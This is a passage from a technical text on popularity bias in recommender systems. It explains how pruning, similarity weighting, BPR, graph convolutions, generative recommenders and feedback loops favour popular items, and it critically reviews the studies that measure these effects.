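Some systems instead remove links from their most popular nodes. *Pixie* (Eksombatchai, Jindal and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier Pinterest recommender that works on a graph of Pins and boards, with a link wherever a user saved a Pin to a board. The recommender starts from a Pin the user recently engaged with, moves to a random board containing it, then to a random Pin on that board. It repeats these steps many times and recommends the Pins it reaches most often.

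A very popular Pin can appear on millions of boards, many of them on unrelated subjects. Pixie therefore reduces each Pin's degree d to d^δ, where δ is below 1, and keeps only the links to the boards that best match the Pin's topic. With δ at 0.91, a Pin on a million boards keeps about 288,000 links, a loss of 71%, while a Pin on ten boards keeps about eight. Pixie also removes the boards with the widest mix of topics.

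The engineers tested the pruning by predicting which Pins users would save next to 100,000 boards. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of recommendations that were correct with the share of saved Pins that the system found. At the best setting, the score was 58% higher than on the full graph, although only about 20% of the links remained. Removing data can therefore improve recommendations if it removes misleading links. But the popular Pins stayed in the graph, and the test did not measure whether less popular Pins gained exposure.

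Google applies a similar idea to features. De Almeida, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Graph Building in Dynamic Environments*, describe a system that builds graphs by linking similar items. It finds possible links by putting items with similar features into the same "buckets". A bucket that contains a large share of all items is a poor sign of similarity, much as two documents are not alike just because both contain the word "the". The system can ignore the largest buckets. It can also give each bucket b a weight of

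log(number of all items / number of items in b)

A bucket with one item in 1,000 then counts about ten times as much as a bucket with half of the items.

The engineers tested both options on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, using a separate model to score how similar the linked products were. The score that 80% of the links exceeded was almost 0.3 with neither option, 0.45 with the weights, and 0.74 when the system ignored the largest 10% of buckets. This filter removes common features, not popular products, so it doesn't directly reduce popularity bias. The main use the paper describes is finding harmful apps in Google's app store, not recommending apps to users.

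### Tracing why an item is missing

When an item is missing from a list, it can be hard to tell which part of the system excluded it. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a test system in which nine retrieval methods each propose up to 200 items. The system combines the proposals, and a ranking model picks the top ten. Using data on films, beauty products and online retail, the researchers examined 258,809 cases in which a user later chose a particular item. For each case, they switched off the retrieval methods in all 512 possible combinations and checked whether the item entered or left the top ten. They repeated this for three ways of combining the proposals, one of which sets a quota for each method, and also tested switching off the quotas.

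In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's top ten. Seven methods had proposed it, but the ranking model put it 15th. Switching off an eighth method, SimpleX-I2I, which had not proposed the film, made no difference on its own. The film was still missing when the researchers switched off three other methods, but it rose to sixth place when they switched off all four. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting competing films, which took up the limited places among the candidates.

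FunnelAudit counts a component as responsible if switching it off changes the outcome, either alone or after switching off others that do not change the outcome by themselves. A component's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the smallest number of other components that must be switched off first. For SimpleX-I2I, κ is 3, so the degree is 1/4. In cases where the item was missing, tests that switched off one component at a time found only 0.34% to 5.19% of the responsible components.

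Even the full search found a responsible component for only 2.44% to 10.20% of the missing items, depending on the dataset and the method of combining proposals. The rest stayed out of the top ten whatever the researchers switched off. The system could still have kept these items out in ways the search could not detect, because the tests could remove proposals but not add missing ones, and they did not change the ranking model, which may have been the main obstacle in many cases.

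The results also come from a reconstructed system, so the percentages may differ in a commercial one. The data included only users with at least ten interactions and only items from the models' training data, so the 258,809 cases could not include an item that an activity filter had removed before training.

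## How trained models favour popular items

An item can pass every threshold in a service and become a candidate, but still rank too low for anyone to see. Models trained on data with a long tail tend to rank popular items highly. This is partly accurate, because a famous film is a better guess than an obscure one for a user with a short history. But the way a model turns links into scores can also add to the imbalance in its data.

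### Counting what people choose together

The simplest recommenders count how many people chose both of two items, as in a shop's "frequently bought together" list. Suppose the shop has n customers, and items i and j have degrees d_i and d_j. If the two purchases had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of customers with both items would be

d_i · d_j / n

A popular item has a high co-purchase count with almost every other item. Suppose that, out of 10,000 customers, 100 bought a paella pan, 5,000 bought bread and 20 bought saffron. By chance alone, 50 of the pan buyers would also have bought bread, and 0.2 would have bought saffron. If the actual numbers are 50 and 15, a ranking by count puts bread first. Yet pan buyers are no more likely than other customers to buy bread, and they are 75 times as likely as the average customer to buy saffron. Klimashevskaia and colleagues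 note that the association rules with the most support in such data usually involve very popular items.

Cosine similarity corrects for part of this by dividing the count by √(d_i · d_j). Bread then scores 0.07 and saffron 0.34. Dividing by the full expected count corrects for more of it, but gives high scores to coincidences. An item with a single buyer who owned the pan would score 100, ahead of saffron's 75.

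Methods based on similar users have the same problem when they add up the similarities of the neighbours who liked an item, since an item with more fans gets a larger sum. Averaging the neighbours' scores avoids this, but then a high score from one neighbour can put an obscure item at the top of the list.

### Pairwise ranking and long embeddings

Matrix factorisation can learn from likes and clicks by comparing pairs of items. The standard method is Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR). For each link between a user u and an item i, the software draws a random item j that the user has no link with, called the negative. It then adjusts the embeddings so that i scores higher than j, by reducing

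−ln σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. As before, a penalty keeps the embeddings small. Leaving the penalty aside, each step changes the items' embeddings as follows:

- q_i becomes q_i + η·w·p_u
- q_j becomes q_j − η·w·p_u

Here η is a fixed step size, and w = 1 − σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j). The weight w is close to 1 when the two items are clearly in the wrong order and close to 0 when they are clearly in the right one.

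Popular items get far more positive steps. With a million links and 3,706 films, as in MovieLens-1M, one pass through the data uses each film as the negative about 270 times on average. A film with 3,000 links moves towards users 3,000 times and away from them at most about 270 times, while a film with ten links moves towards users ten times and away about 270 times.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, express the total expected pull from an item's links as

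change in q_i ∝ d_i × (average embedding of the users linked to i)

The pull on an item grows with the item's degree. The direction of the pull also depends on popularity, because a very popular item's audience resembles the whole user population, while each niche item's audience differs from it in its own way. Popular items therefore all move far in roughly the same direction, towards the average user.

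Liu, Yin and colleagues drew a line from the average embedding of the least popular 5% of items to that of the most popular 5%. In a model trained on MovieLens-1M, the correlation between an item's popularity and its position along this line was 0.99. Drawing the line this way guarantees some correlation, but not one this strong.

Popular items' embeddings also tend to be long, like those of the new products that GoRec favoured. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions*, split the dot product into lengths and an angle. The user's own length is the same for every item, so the ranking depends only on

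(length of q_i) × cos(angle between p_u and q_i)

A popular film whose vector has length 3 and a cosine of 0.5 with the user's vector scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. It ranks above a niche film with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, which scores 0.9, even though the niche film is a much closer match. *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 between vector length and popularity in models trained with BPR. Ranking by cosine alone removes the effect of length, but popular items in these models still had high cosines with users who had no interest in them, as expected if the vectors of popular items all point towards the average user.

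The training schedule can also affect how much a model favours popular items. In a study of a social media service, *Monitoring the Evolution of Behavioural Embeddings in Social Media Recommendation* (2023), embeddings grew much longer with more views when engineers updated the model in large batches, and popular posts received more than 60% of the views. The growth was weaker with real-time updates.

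A popular item's long embedding is reasonable in itself, since popularity helps predict what people will choose. But a model favours popular items more than this justifies when its embeddings contain too few numbers. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) varied how many numbers each embedding contains and found that using fewer led to more recommendations of popular items. With very few numbers, the model can capture only the strongest patterns in the data, and the strongest is usually overall popularity. It first loses the patterns that distinguish one small group's tastes from another's.

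### Repeated averaging over the graph

Graph models start with an embedding for every user and item and then repeatedly combine each node's embedding with those of its neighbours in the user–item graph. LightGCN, a widely used model of this kind, computes each new layer as

new q_i = Σ p_u / (√d_i · √d_u), summed over the users linked to item i

and does the same for users, with the roles reversed. The final embedding usually combines all the layers. An isolated item has nothing to sum, so every layer after the starting one is zero.

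The division by the square roots is called degree normalisation. It reduces the influence of each link to a popular item, but does not cancel the advantage of having many links. In the six-user example with a rating threshold of 4, film P has four likes, from three users with two likes each and one user with three. Film U has one like, from a user with two. If every user starts with the same embedding of length 1, then after one layer

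- P has length (1/√4) × (3/√2 + 1/√3) = 1.35
- U has length (1/√1) × (1/√2) = 0.71

Without normalisation, the lengths would be 4 and 1. A full average, which divides by d_i instead of its square root and ignores the users' degrees, would make both lengths 1. *PBiLoss* (2025) describes a version with a setting r that shifts the normalisation between the two sides of the graph, where r = 0.5 gives LightGCN's formula.

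More layers strengthen the effect. On a connected graph, repeated averaging brings each node's embedding closer to one common vector multiplied by √d, where d is the node's number of connections, so items' embeddings come to differ only by popularity. A further layer would not change this pattern, because an item with d_i connections would add up d_i copies of the common vector, each divided by √d_i, and get √d_i times that vector again. Practical models use only a few layers and stop well short of this pattern.

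Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, measured the change on Gowalla. As they added layers to LightGCN, accuracy rose gradually, but the share of top-20 places that went to the less popular 80% of items fell sharply. They also derived how strongly an item influences the embeddings of users it can reach during training:

influence ∝ d_i^(3/2)

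A factor of d_i comes from the number of links the model trains on, and a factor of √d_i comes from the averaging, so an item with 100 times as many links has about 1,000 times the influence. The derivation assumes that the rest of the expression is about equal for all items. In a check on a trained model, the rest varied much less with popularity than the degree term did.

Their remedy estimates the excess influence of popular nodes and subtracts it at each layer, without retraining the model. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) also corrects a graph model after training, and reports better recommendations of both popular and niche items. If a correction improves both, some of the original bias was error, and removing it did not require giving up accuracy.

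### Generative recommenders

Generative recommenders, which produce an item's Semantic ID one code at a time, also favour popular items. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on Amazon data in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, which is about popularity bias despite its title. They counted the top 20% of items as popular, and these items made up more than 97% of recommendations. In one count, LC-Rec recommended popular items 24,212 times and all the others 560 times.

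During training, the model gives each possible next code c a probability P(c). Each example then changes the score of c in proportion to

- 1 − P(c), if c is the correct code
- −P(c), if another code is correct

A code that occurs mainly in rare items is seldom the correct answer during training, so nearly all its updates lower its score. Yin and colleagues call this gradient starvation. They argue that it makes the model overestimate popular codes, and that the error multiplies at each point where a rare item's ID branches off from those of popular items. If the model overestimates the popular code by a factor of 1.5 at each of three branches, it underestimates the rare item relative to the popular ones by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

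The first step of this argument is weaker than the second. If c is correct in a share f of similar cases, the average change is f(1 − P) − (1 − f)P = f − P. The negative changes therefore stop outweighing the positive ones once the model's probability P matches the real frequency f. The derivation drops the positive term for rare codes, so it explains why those codes move down but not why they should move down too far. The claim that the bias is excessive depends on the measured results.

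Larger models helped somewhat. When LC-Rec's language model grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, the share of users whose next item appeared in the top ten rose from 9.8% to 11.7%. For less popular items, it rose from 0.21% to 0.92%. The gap shrank considerably in relative terms but remained large, consistent with the statement in the paper's introduction that scale does not cure the bias.

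The recommender system Ghost first assigns codes to popular items. Each less popular item then reuses the codes of the most similar popular item and adds a few of its own, so the two items' codes diverge at a known point. Training also penalises the model for proposing certain similar popular items when the correct answer is a less popular one. The share of recommendations going to less popular items rose from 2% to 38%. On musical instruments, the hit rate for less popular items rose from 0.40% to 1.73%, and most of the gain came from the new codes. Across the three datasets, the overall hit rate was on average 7.46% lower than LC-Rec's.

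### Measuring the effect on different users

These mechanisms may affect users very differently, since somebody who loves blockbusters loses little when a system recommends blockbusters. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, proposed a way to measure this. Let φ(i) be the share of all users who have rated item i. The group average popularity (GAP) of a group g is

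GAP(g) = average over users in g of (average φ(i) over that user's items)

They calculate it once for the items in users' profiles, GAP_p, and once for the items recommended to them, GAP_r. The percentage change is

ΔGAP(g) = 100% × (GAP_r − GAP_p) / GAP_p

In the six-user example, E likes films P and U, and F likes Q and T. P and Q have four likes each, and U and T have one each. Each profile has an average popularity of (4/6 + 1/6)/2 = 0.42. A system that counts shared likes would recommend Q to E and P to F, so the average popularity of the recommendations (GAP_r) is 0.67, which is 60% higher than that of the profiles (ΔGAP = +60%).

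Users A and C, who like both P and Q, show a limitation of the measure. The only liked films they haven't rated are S, T and U, each with a popularity of 0.17. Recommending any of these gives a ΔGAP of −75%, because A and C have already rated the popular films.

The percentages also depend on how popular the items in each group's profiles already are. Suppose the average popularity is 5% in niche users' profiles and 20% in blockbuster fans' profiles, and everyone gets the same list, with an average of 30%. ΔGAP is then +500% for the niche users and +50% for the blockbuster fans. ΔGAP is a reasonable measure of how far a list departs from someone's past choices, but not of whether they would have liked the list.

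### Three studies of niche tastes

Abdollahpouri and colleagues applied the measure to MovieLens-1M. They counted the 20% most-rated films as popular and sorted users by the share of popular films in their profiles. They called the bottom 20% niche, the top 20% blockbuster-focused, and the rest diverse. With all four collaborative filtering algorithms, niche users had the largest ΔGAP. They were also the most active group, so a lack of data about them cannot explain the result. The study did not compare accuracy between the groups.

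Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis with 3,000 users of the music service Last.fm and 352,805 artists. They grouped users by how closely their listening matched that of all Last.fm users. All the personalised algorithms recommended popular artists more often, but ΔGAP did not differ clearly between the groups. Predictions were still least accurate for users with the least mainstream tastes. With user-based nearest neighbours (UserKNN), the average error on a scale from 0 to 1,000 was 49.8 for this group, 42.5 for the middle group and 46.0 for the most mainstream group. The researchers suspected that the much larger number of items had changed the ΔGAP results.

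The third study, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan, 2022), used ratings from the site Book-Crossing. As with films, niche readers had the largest ΔGAP, and they also got the least accurate recommendations. Readers of bestsellers got the most accurate ones despite having the shortest profiles. But the algorithms differed from one another much more than in the other studies. BPR and a neural model called NeuMF behaved almost like a plain bestseller list, while three forms of matrix factorisation that predict ratings showed no preference for popular books.

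The researchers also filtered the book data heavily, reducing it from about 340,000 books to 6,921, or about 2%. They removed records without a score, then users and books with fewer than five ratings. Even the "niche" books therefore had ratings from at least five people in the filtered data, and the results don't cover more obscure titles.

### Why the studies disagreed

Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, ran 11 algorithms on all three kinds of data and varied how they grouped the users and tested the algorithms. Much of the disagreement came from a detail that readers could easily overlook, namely which items an algorithm was allowed to recommend:

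- **Films:** any item that the user had not rated in the training data. The paper did not state this, and Daniil and colleagues learned it from its authors.
- **Music:** only items in the user's own test data, which the user had already chosen.
- **Books:** any item at all, including those the user had rated in the training data.

The music study's rule leaves an algorithm almost no choice. A user with eight items in the test data gets all eight in a list of ten, whatever the algorithm. Popular items are in more users' test data, so they appear in more lists. The next table gives the correlation between an item's popularity and how often the algorithms recommended it, averaged over the 11 algorithms:

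| Data | Films study's rule | Music study's rule | Books study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Books | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The music study's rule produced a high correlation on every dataset, so the size of the music catalogue cannot be the main explanation. On the book data, the average user had about 14 ratings and so only about three test items, and all 11 algorithms had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92. The rule also hid differences between algorithms. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), for example, had a correlation of 0.80 on films under the music study's rule and −0.05 under the films study's own rule.

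Daniil and colleagues consider the films study's rule the most realistic, because recommenders usually suggest things a person has not yet tried. Under that rule, and with groups based on the share of popular artists in each profile, the music data gave these results for six of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | ΔGAP, niche | ΔGAP, diverse | ΔGAP, blockbuster | nDCG@10, niche | nDCG@10, blockbuster |
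|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | +581% | +324% | +214% | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| NeuMF | +383% | +215% | +138% | 0.279 | 0.550 |
| VAECF (neural) | +119% | +158% | +133% | 0.448 | 0.594 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | −8% | −5% | −20% | 0.307 | 0.282 |
| UserKNN | −58% | −82% | −87% | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| NMF | −79% | −87% | −91% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

For niche users, BPR recommended artists who were nearly seven times as popular as those in their profiles. UserKNN and NMF avoided popular artists, but their recommendations were very inaccurate, with nDCG@10 no higher than 0.015 for any group. A low ΔGAP isn't useful if an algorithm achieves it by recommending obscure artists that users don't want. Weighted matrix factorisation was fairly accurate and recommended artists about as popular as those in users' profiles, so an algorithm can make usable recommendations without strong popularity bias.

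The results also depend on who counts as a niche user. When Daniil and colleagues switched to the music study's grouping, weighted matrix factorisation became clearly less accurate for niche users than for mainstream ones (0.225 compared with 0.338). With hierarchical Poisson factorisation, the group with the largest ΔGAP changed from the niche users to the most mainstream group.

They also filtered their music data, removing artists with fewer than 20 listeners in the sample to keep some algorithms from crashing. This cut the number of artists from 352,805 to 12,690. They checked that this did not change the conclusions by repeating the music study's analysis on the smaller dataset. But that analysis used the rule that favours popular items almost regardless of the algorithm, so it was a weak test of the filter's effect.

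Later work supports the finding on accuracy more firmly than the one on ΔGAP. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, compared three equal groups of users on music, film and anime data. For both algorithms tested, users with the least interest in popular items had the largest prediction errors in all three domains. For films and anime, they also had the largest ΔGAP. With UserKNN on films, ΔGAP was 64%, 37% and 20%, from the least to the most popularity-oriented group. Music was again the exception. Kowald attributes this to people playing the same artists repeatedly, which ΔGAP ignores. The choice of candidate items could also have affected these percentages, but not the prediction errors, because researchers can calculate those only for items a user has rated.

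### Small settings in a nearest-neighbour method

One difference remained. The films study had found a strong link between popularity and recommendations for UserKNN, but the reproduction found none, even with the same data and the same candidate rule. Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, therefore examined that algorithm's settings. They kept the links from the filtered book data, replaced the real ratings with artificial ones, and tried several versions of UserKNN. These are the correlations between popularity and recommendation frequency for three of their five artificial datasets:

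| Artificial ratings | Minimum similarity 0, one neighbour | Minimum similarity 0, two neighbours | Minimum similarity −1, one neighbour | Minimum similarity −1, two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Higher for popular books | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Lower for popular books | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The algorithm considers a book only if a minimum number of the user's neighbours have rated it. Raising that minimum from one to two had a large effect when the ratings were random and there was no taste to learn. Suppose each person who rated a book has a 5% chance of being one of a given user's neighbours. A book with five ratings then has a 23% chance of being rated by at least one neighbour, but only a 2% chance of being rated by at least two. For a book with 100 ratings, the chances are 99% and 96%. The minimum works like an activity filter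 inside the algorithm, applied separately for each user.

A minimum similarity of −1 also includes people whose tastes are the opposite of the user's, and the algorithm counts their opinions in reverse. When everybody dislikes popular books, these people do too, so their dislike counts in favour of recommending those books.

Two common software packages differ in these settings. LensKit uses a minimum similarity of 0 by default, while Cornac always uses −1, and researchers cannot raise its minimum number of neighbours. Two papers could therefore report opposite conclusions about "UserKNN" on the same data. The artificial ratings were deliberately extreme, and none of the versions ranked books well (the highest nDCG@10 was 0.025), so the exact correlations are unlikely to carry over to a real service.

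### Weighting rare observations more heavily

A common remedy changes the training data's weights instead of the model. Inverse propensity weighting gives each observation a weight of one over its probability of being seen, the propensity. An observation with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. If L(u, i) is the model's error on user u and item i, and p(u, i) is the propensity, training minimises

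Σ L(u, i) / p(u, i), summed over the observed pairs

On average, this weighted sum of errors equals the total error over all pairs, seen and unseen. A pair with error L is seen with probability p and weighted by 1/p when seen, so its expected contribution is p × L/p = L.

The average is correct, but single datasets can be far off. Suppose two films each have 100 fans, and a fan's like enters the data with a probability of 0.5 for the first film and 0.05 for the second. The data contain about 50 likes for the first film and five for the second, and the weights turn both numbers into estimates of about 100. The variance of each estimate is

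100 × (1 − p) / p

which gives a standard deviation of 10 for the first film and 44 for the second. One additional like raises the second film's estimate by 20. A model trained with such weights can depend heavily on a handful of records. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap of 10 would halve the second film's average estimate to 50 and bring back part of the bias.

Selective rating also makes the propensities hard to estimate, so many methods use popularity as a substitute. Liu, Yin and colleagues describe inverse propensity weighting in recommenders as reducing the weight of popular items' links. This weighting treats popularity as if it came entirely from exposure, so it also reduces the weight of films that are popular because people love them.

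Weighting cannot restore an item whose probability of being seen is zero, because the data contain no observations of it to weight. The weight would also be undefined, since the formula divides by that probability. An activity filter creates such cases. A film with only three fans can never enter the training data if the filter requires ten likes.

Filters also distort the estimates for items that sometimes pass. The film with 100 fans and a propensity of 0.05 collects ten or more likes only about 3% of the time. If a filter removes items with fewer than ten likes, the film's weighted estimate is zero in about 97% of datasets and at least 200 in the others. The average estimate is about 6, far below the true 100. Correct weights would have to include the chance of passing the filter, which would make them very large. A more practical solution is to use the unfiltered records or, if the service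 has never shown the item, to show it to some users and record what they do.

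## The feedback loop: how recommendations become training data

The feedback loop is one source of the gaps in a recommender's data. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. Exposure: the system ranks its candidates and shows each user a few of them.
2. Choice: the user picks one of these, finds something else through search or a link, or leaves.
3. Recording: the service stores the choice as a new link in the user–item graph. It learns nothing about items the user never came across.
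4. Retraining: the model learns from the enlarged data and determines the next round of exposure.

Popular items can gain an extra advantage at the exposure step if the ranking gives them more than their share of attention, or at retraining if a filter removes items with few records.

### Two equally good items

Suppose a service has two items, and users are equally likely to click on either when they see it. One has 60 clicks and the other has 40, perhaps because it arrived later. The next 100 clicks depend on how the service allocates exposure:

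| Rule for exposure | Expected clicks after 100 more | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past clicks | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| Always show the leader | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| In proportion, but only for items with at least 50 clicks | 160 and 40 | 80% |

Under the proportional rule, the leader gets each new click with a probability equal to its current share. Its expected share after one more click is (60 + 0.6)/101, which is still 60%. On average, the loop preserves the existing inequality without increasing it.

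Individual outcomes vary around that average. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after a game in which each ball drawn from an urn is returned with another of the same colour. The shares eventually settle at a level that depends on chance. According to *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024), the final shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which for two items is a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If the items start with 60 and 40 clicks, the leader's final share has a 95% chance of falling between about 50% and 69%. If they start with 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%. If they start with one click each, every final split is equally likely.

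A proportional loop can turn early luck into a lasting difference in clicks between equally good items. If both items start with one click, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to an average of 0.25. If they start with 60 and 40 clicks, it stays close to 0.10.

Other rules narrow or widen the gap between the items' shares. Suppose exposure is proportional to clicks raised to some power. With a power of 2, the leader gets 69% of the next showings instead of 60%, and with a power of ½ it gets 55%. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a survey of such processes, describes a two-item recommendation model that works this way. The items' shares of clicks eventually even out if the power is below 1, and all new clicks eventually go to one item if it is above 1. A recommender that always fills its few slots with the highest-scoring items is closer to the "always show the leader" rule than to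 the proportional one.

The minimum of 50 clicks has the same effect as always showing the leader, except that the trailing item needs only ten clicks from search, links or advertising to become eligible again, instead of having to overtake a leader that keeps gaining clicks. If it can't get those ten, it is excluded permanently. Even if users were twice as likely to click on it, the service would have no record of this. An item that once passed can also drop out later if the service counts only recent clicks. The thresholds that companies describe publicly are often milder, because an item without its own embedding can still appear.

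### Early models of the loop

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a loop in which recommendations change what a person likes. In their model, a user has a level of interest μ in each item and, when shown the item, clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click changes the interest by a small amount δ, and a non-click changes it by −δ. They call the reinforcement of interest through repeated exposure an "echo chamber" and use "filter bubble" only for the system's narrow selection.

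They call a user's interests degenerate if these drift without limit from where they began. Let D(t) be the distance between the interests at time t and at the start. There are two versions:

- weak degeneracy: D(t) exceeds any given level at some point, but may come back
- strong degeneracy: D(t) goes to infinity and stays away

Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy follows if, roughly, high interest can always rise further and low interest can always fall further. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, the steps are limited in size and interest that is already very high or very low consistently tends to become more extreme. The condition for weak degeneracy is so mild that even an interest that keeps returning to the middle can meet it, since it will stray arbitrarily far given unlimited time. The weak theorem is therefore little evidence of a practical problem.

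The simulation had 100 items, and the system showed five of them at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Drift was fastest when the system was given the strength of each item's reinforcement, and slowest when it chose items at random. Two bandit algorithms, which show a mix of known favourites and uncertain options, fell in between. The paper also states that interest in every item moves to an extreme, but this can't be right for the roughly half of the items with a negative δ, where a click lowers interest and pulls it back towards the middle.

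The speed is also an assumption. With δ at its maximum of 0.01, raising an interest from 0 to 5 takes at least 500 showings. By then the chance of a click is 99%, so any further "degeneration" hardly changes what the user does. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models 100 users whose behaviour changes but whose tastes stay fixed. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user chooses one item they haven't chosen before. Users know most of an item's value to them in advance, and are more likely to choose items near the top of the list they are shown.

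To measure how alike two users' histories are, they used the Jaccard index:

J = number of items both users chose / number of items either user chose

If two people have ten items each and share five of them, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable, because people with the same tastes should end up with the same items. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each result with that of an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences.

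When the algorithms trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When the algorithms retrained every round, similarity kept growing past that level without a matching gain in value to users. This happened with popularity ranking, matrix factorisation, content-based recommendation and recommendation based on friends' choices, but not with random recommendation. Users who got less value also tended to be more homogenised, though this correlation does not show that homogenisation caused the loss. Matrix factorisation and content-based recommendation made users about equally similar, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly across items.

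The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the version trained once collected 50 rounds of data before it began making recommendations, while the retrained version began after ten. Some of the early difference could come from starting with less data.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from the real ratings in MovieLens-1M. In each round, they trained an algorithm, gave every user a list, simulated a choice that favoured the top of the list, and added a made-up rating for the chosen film to the user's record. With BPR, UserKNN and a plain popularity list, the average popularity of recommended films rose over the rounds and catalogue coverage fell. BPR changed most, although its coverage had been relatively high at the start.

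They also derived how the data shift. Let |D| be the number of ratings, K the number of new ones, and θ the amount by which recommended films are more popular than those in the data. After one round, the average popularity in the data rises by

K·θ / (|D| + K)

If each of the 6,040 users adds one film to the million existing ratings, the average rises by 0.6% of θ. The derivation assumes that θ is positive, so it shows how existing popularity bias accumulates but doesn't explain why that bias exists. In the proportional version of the two-item example, θ is 0, so the average does not change.

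Genre preferences in men's and women's records also converged, and women's records moved further from their starting point. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men's much larger share of the ratings. Profile length may also have contributed. Women had an average of 144 ratings and men 174, so adding the same number of films changes the average woman's profile more. The simulation had no users who chose films on their own, so it can't show how much of the shift would have happened without recommendations.

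### The diversity paradox

Recommendations might broaden what each person consumes while making overall consumption more concentrated, which researchers call the diversity paradox. This can happen if every shopper tries the same bestseller for the first time, because each shopper's own purchases become more varied while sales across products become more unequal.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how often people follow recommendations. In its model, each choice comes from the recommender's top 20 with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise, the person chooses from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own history and 20% random items they have never tried. The study ran eight algorithms at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The simulation covered two years, with monthly retraining, and each user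 made as many choices per day as in the real records.

The data were Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and Last.fm listening records from 2006 to 2008. An activity filter kept only users active in at least three months of every year. This left 1,021 of 5,027 Amazon users and 366 of 992 Last.fm users, so the results describe regular users. The filtered Amazon data have 1,448 "items", which must be product categories such as coffee, because the original data contain 939,082 products in 1,871 categories. The Last.fm items are artists.

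They used two Gini coefficients. The collective one measures how unequally all purchases are spread over items. The individual one measures how unequally one person's purchases are spread over the items that person has bought. A shopper who has bought from four categories, including coffee, once each scores 0. After eight more coffee purchases, the counts are 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the coefficient is 0.5. Someone who buys only coffee also scores 0, because the individual coefficient measures how evenly a person's purchases are spread, not how many different things they try.

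At the end of the two years, sales on Amazon were more concentrated when adoption was higher. With SpectralCF, a graph model, the collective coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always followed them. The increases were similarly steep with BPR and with DCN-V2, a neural model that also uses product and user features. The average similarity between users more than doubled with these three algorithms. In one example with SpectralCF, coffee had 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets had 86% fewer.

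On Last.fm, the collective coefficient changed much less and was often highest at intermediate adoption rates. User similarity rose by at most 15%. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing listeners.

Three algorithms concentrated Amazon sales strongly, and much of that concentration may come from how few categories they recommended to begin with. In the accuracy tests that Barlacchi and colleagues ran before the simulation, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the categories (about 25), DCN-V2 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five algorithms recommended between 39% and 71%. The study did not include a control that trained each model only once, which would have separated this effect from the effect of retraining.

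For individuals, the answer depended on which comparison the researchers made. These invented numbers for the individual coefficient illustrate the pattern:

| Adoption rate | Start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Barlacchi and colleagues found that people who follow recommendations more often end up with more evenly spread consumption than people who follow them less often, but that consumption in both groups becomes less even over time. On Amazon, however, the differences between adoption rates were small, and some algorithms showed a slight rise at moderate rates. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory because the feedback loop reduces it over time.

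That conclusion goes further than the results. The individual coefficient rose along a similar path at every adoption rate, apparently including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so something other than the recommender could have caused the rise. The rule for independent choices relies heavily on a person's past purchases, which by itself favours repetition. The coefficient may also rise because histories get longer, as in the coffee example. Comparing the coefficients at different adoption rates on the same date gives a better estimate of the recommender's effect. By that comparison, recommendations spread individual consumption more evenly in most cases.

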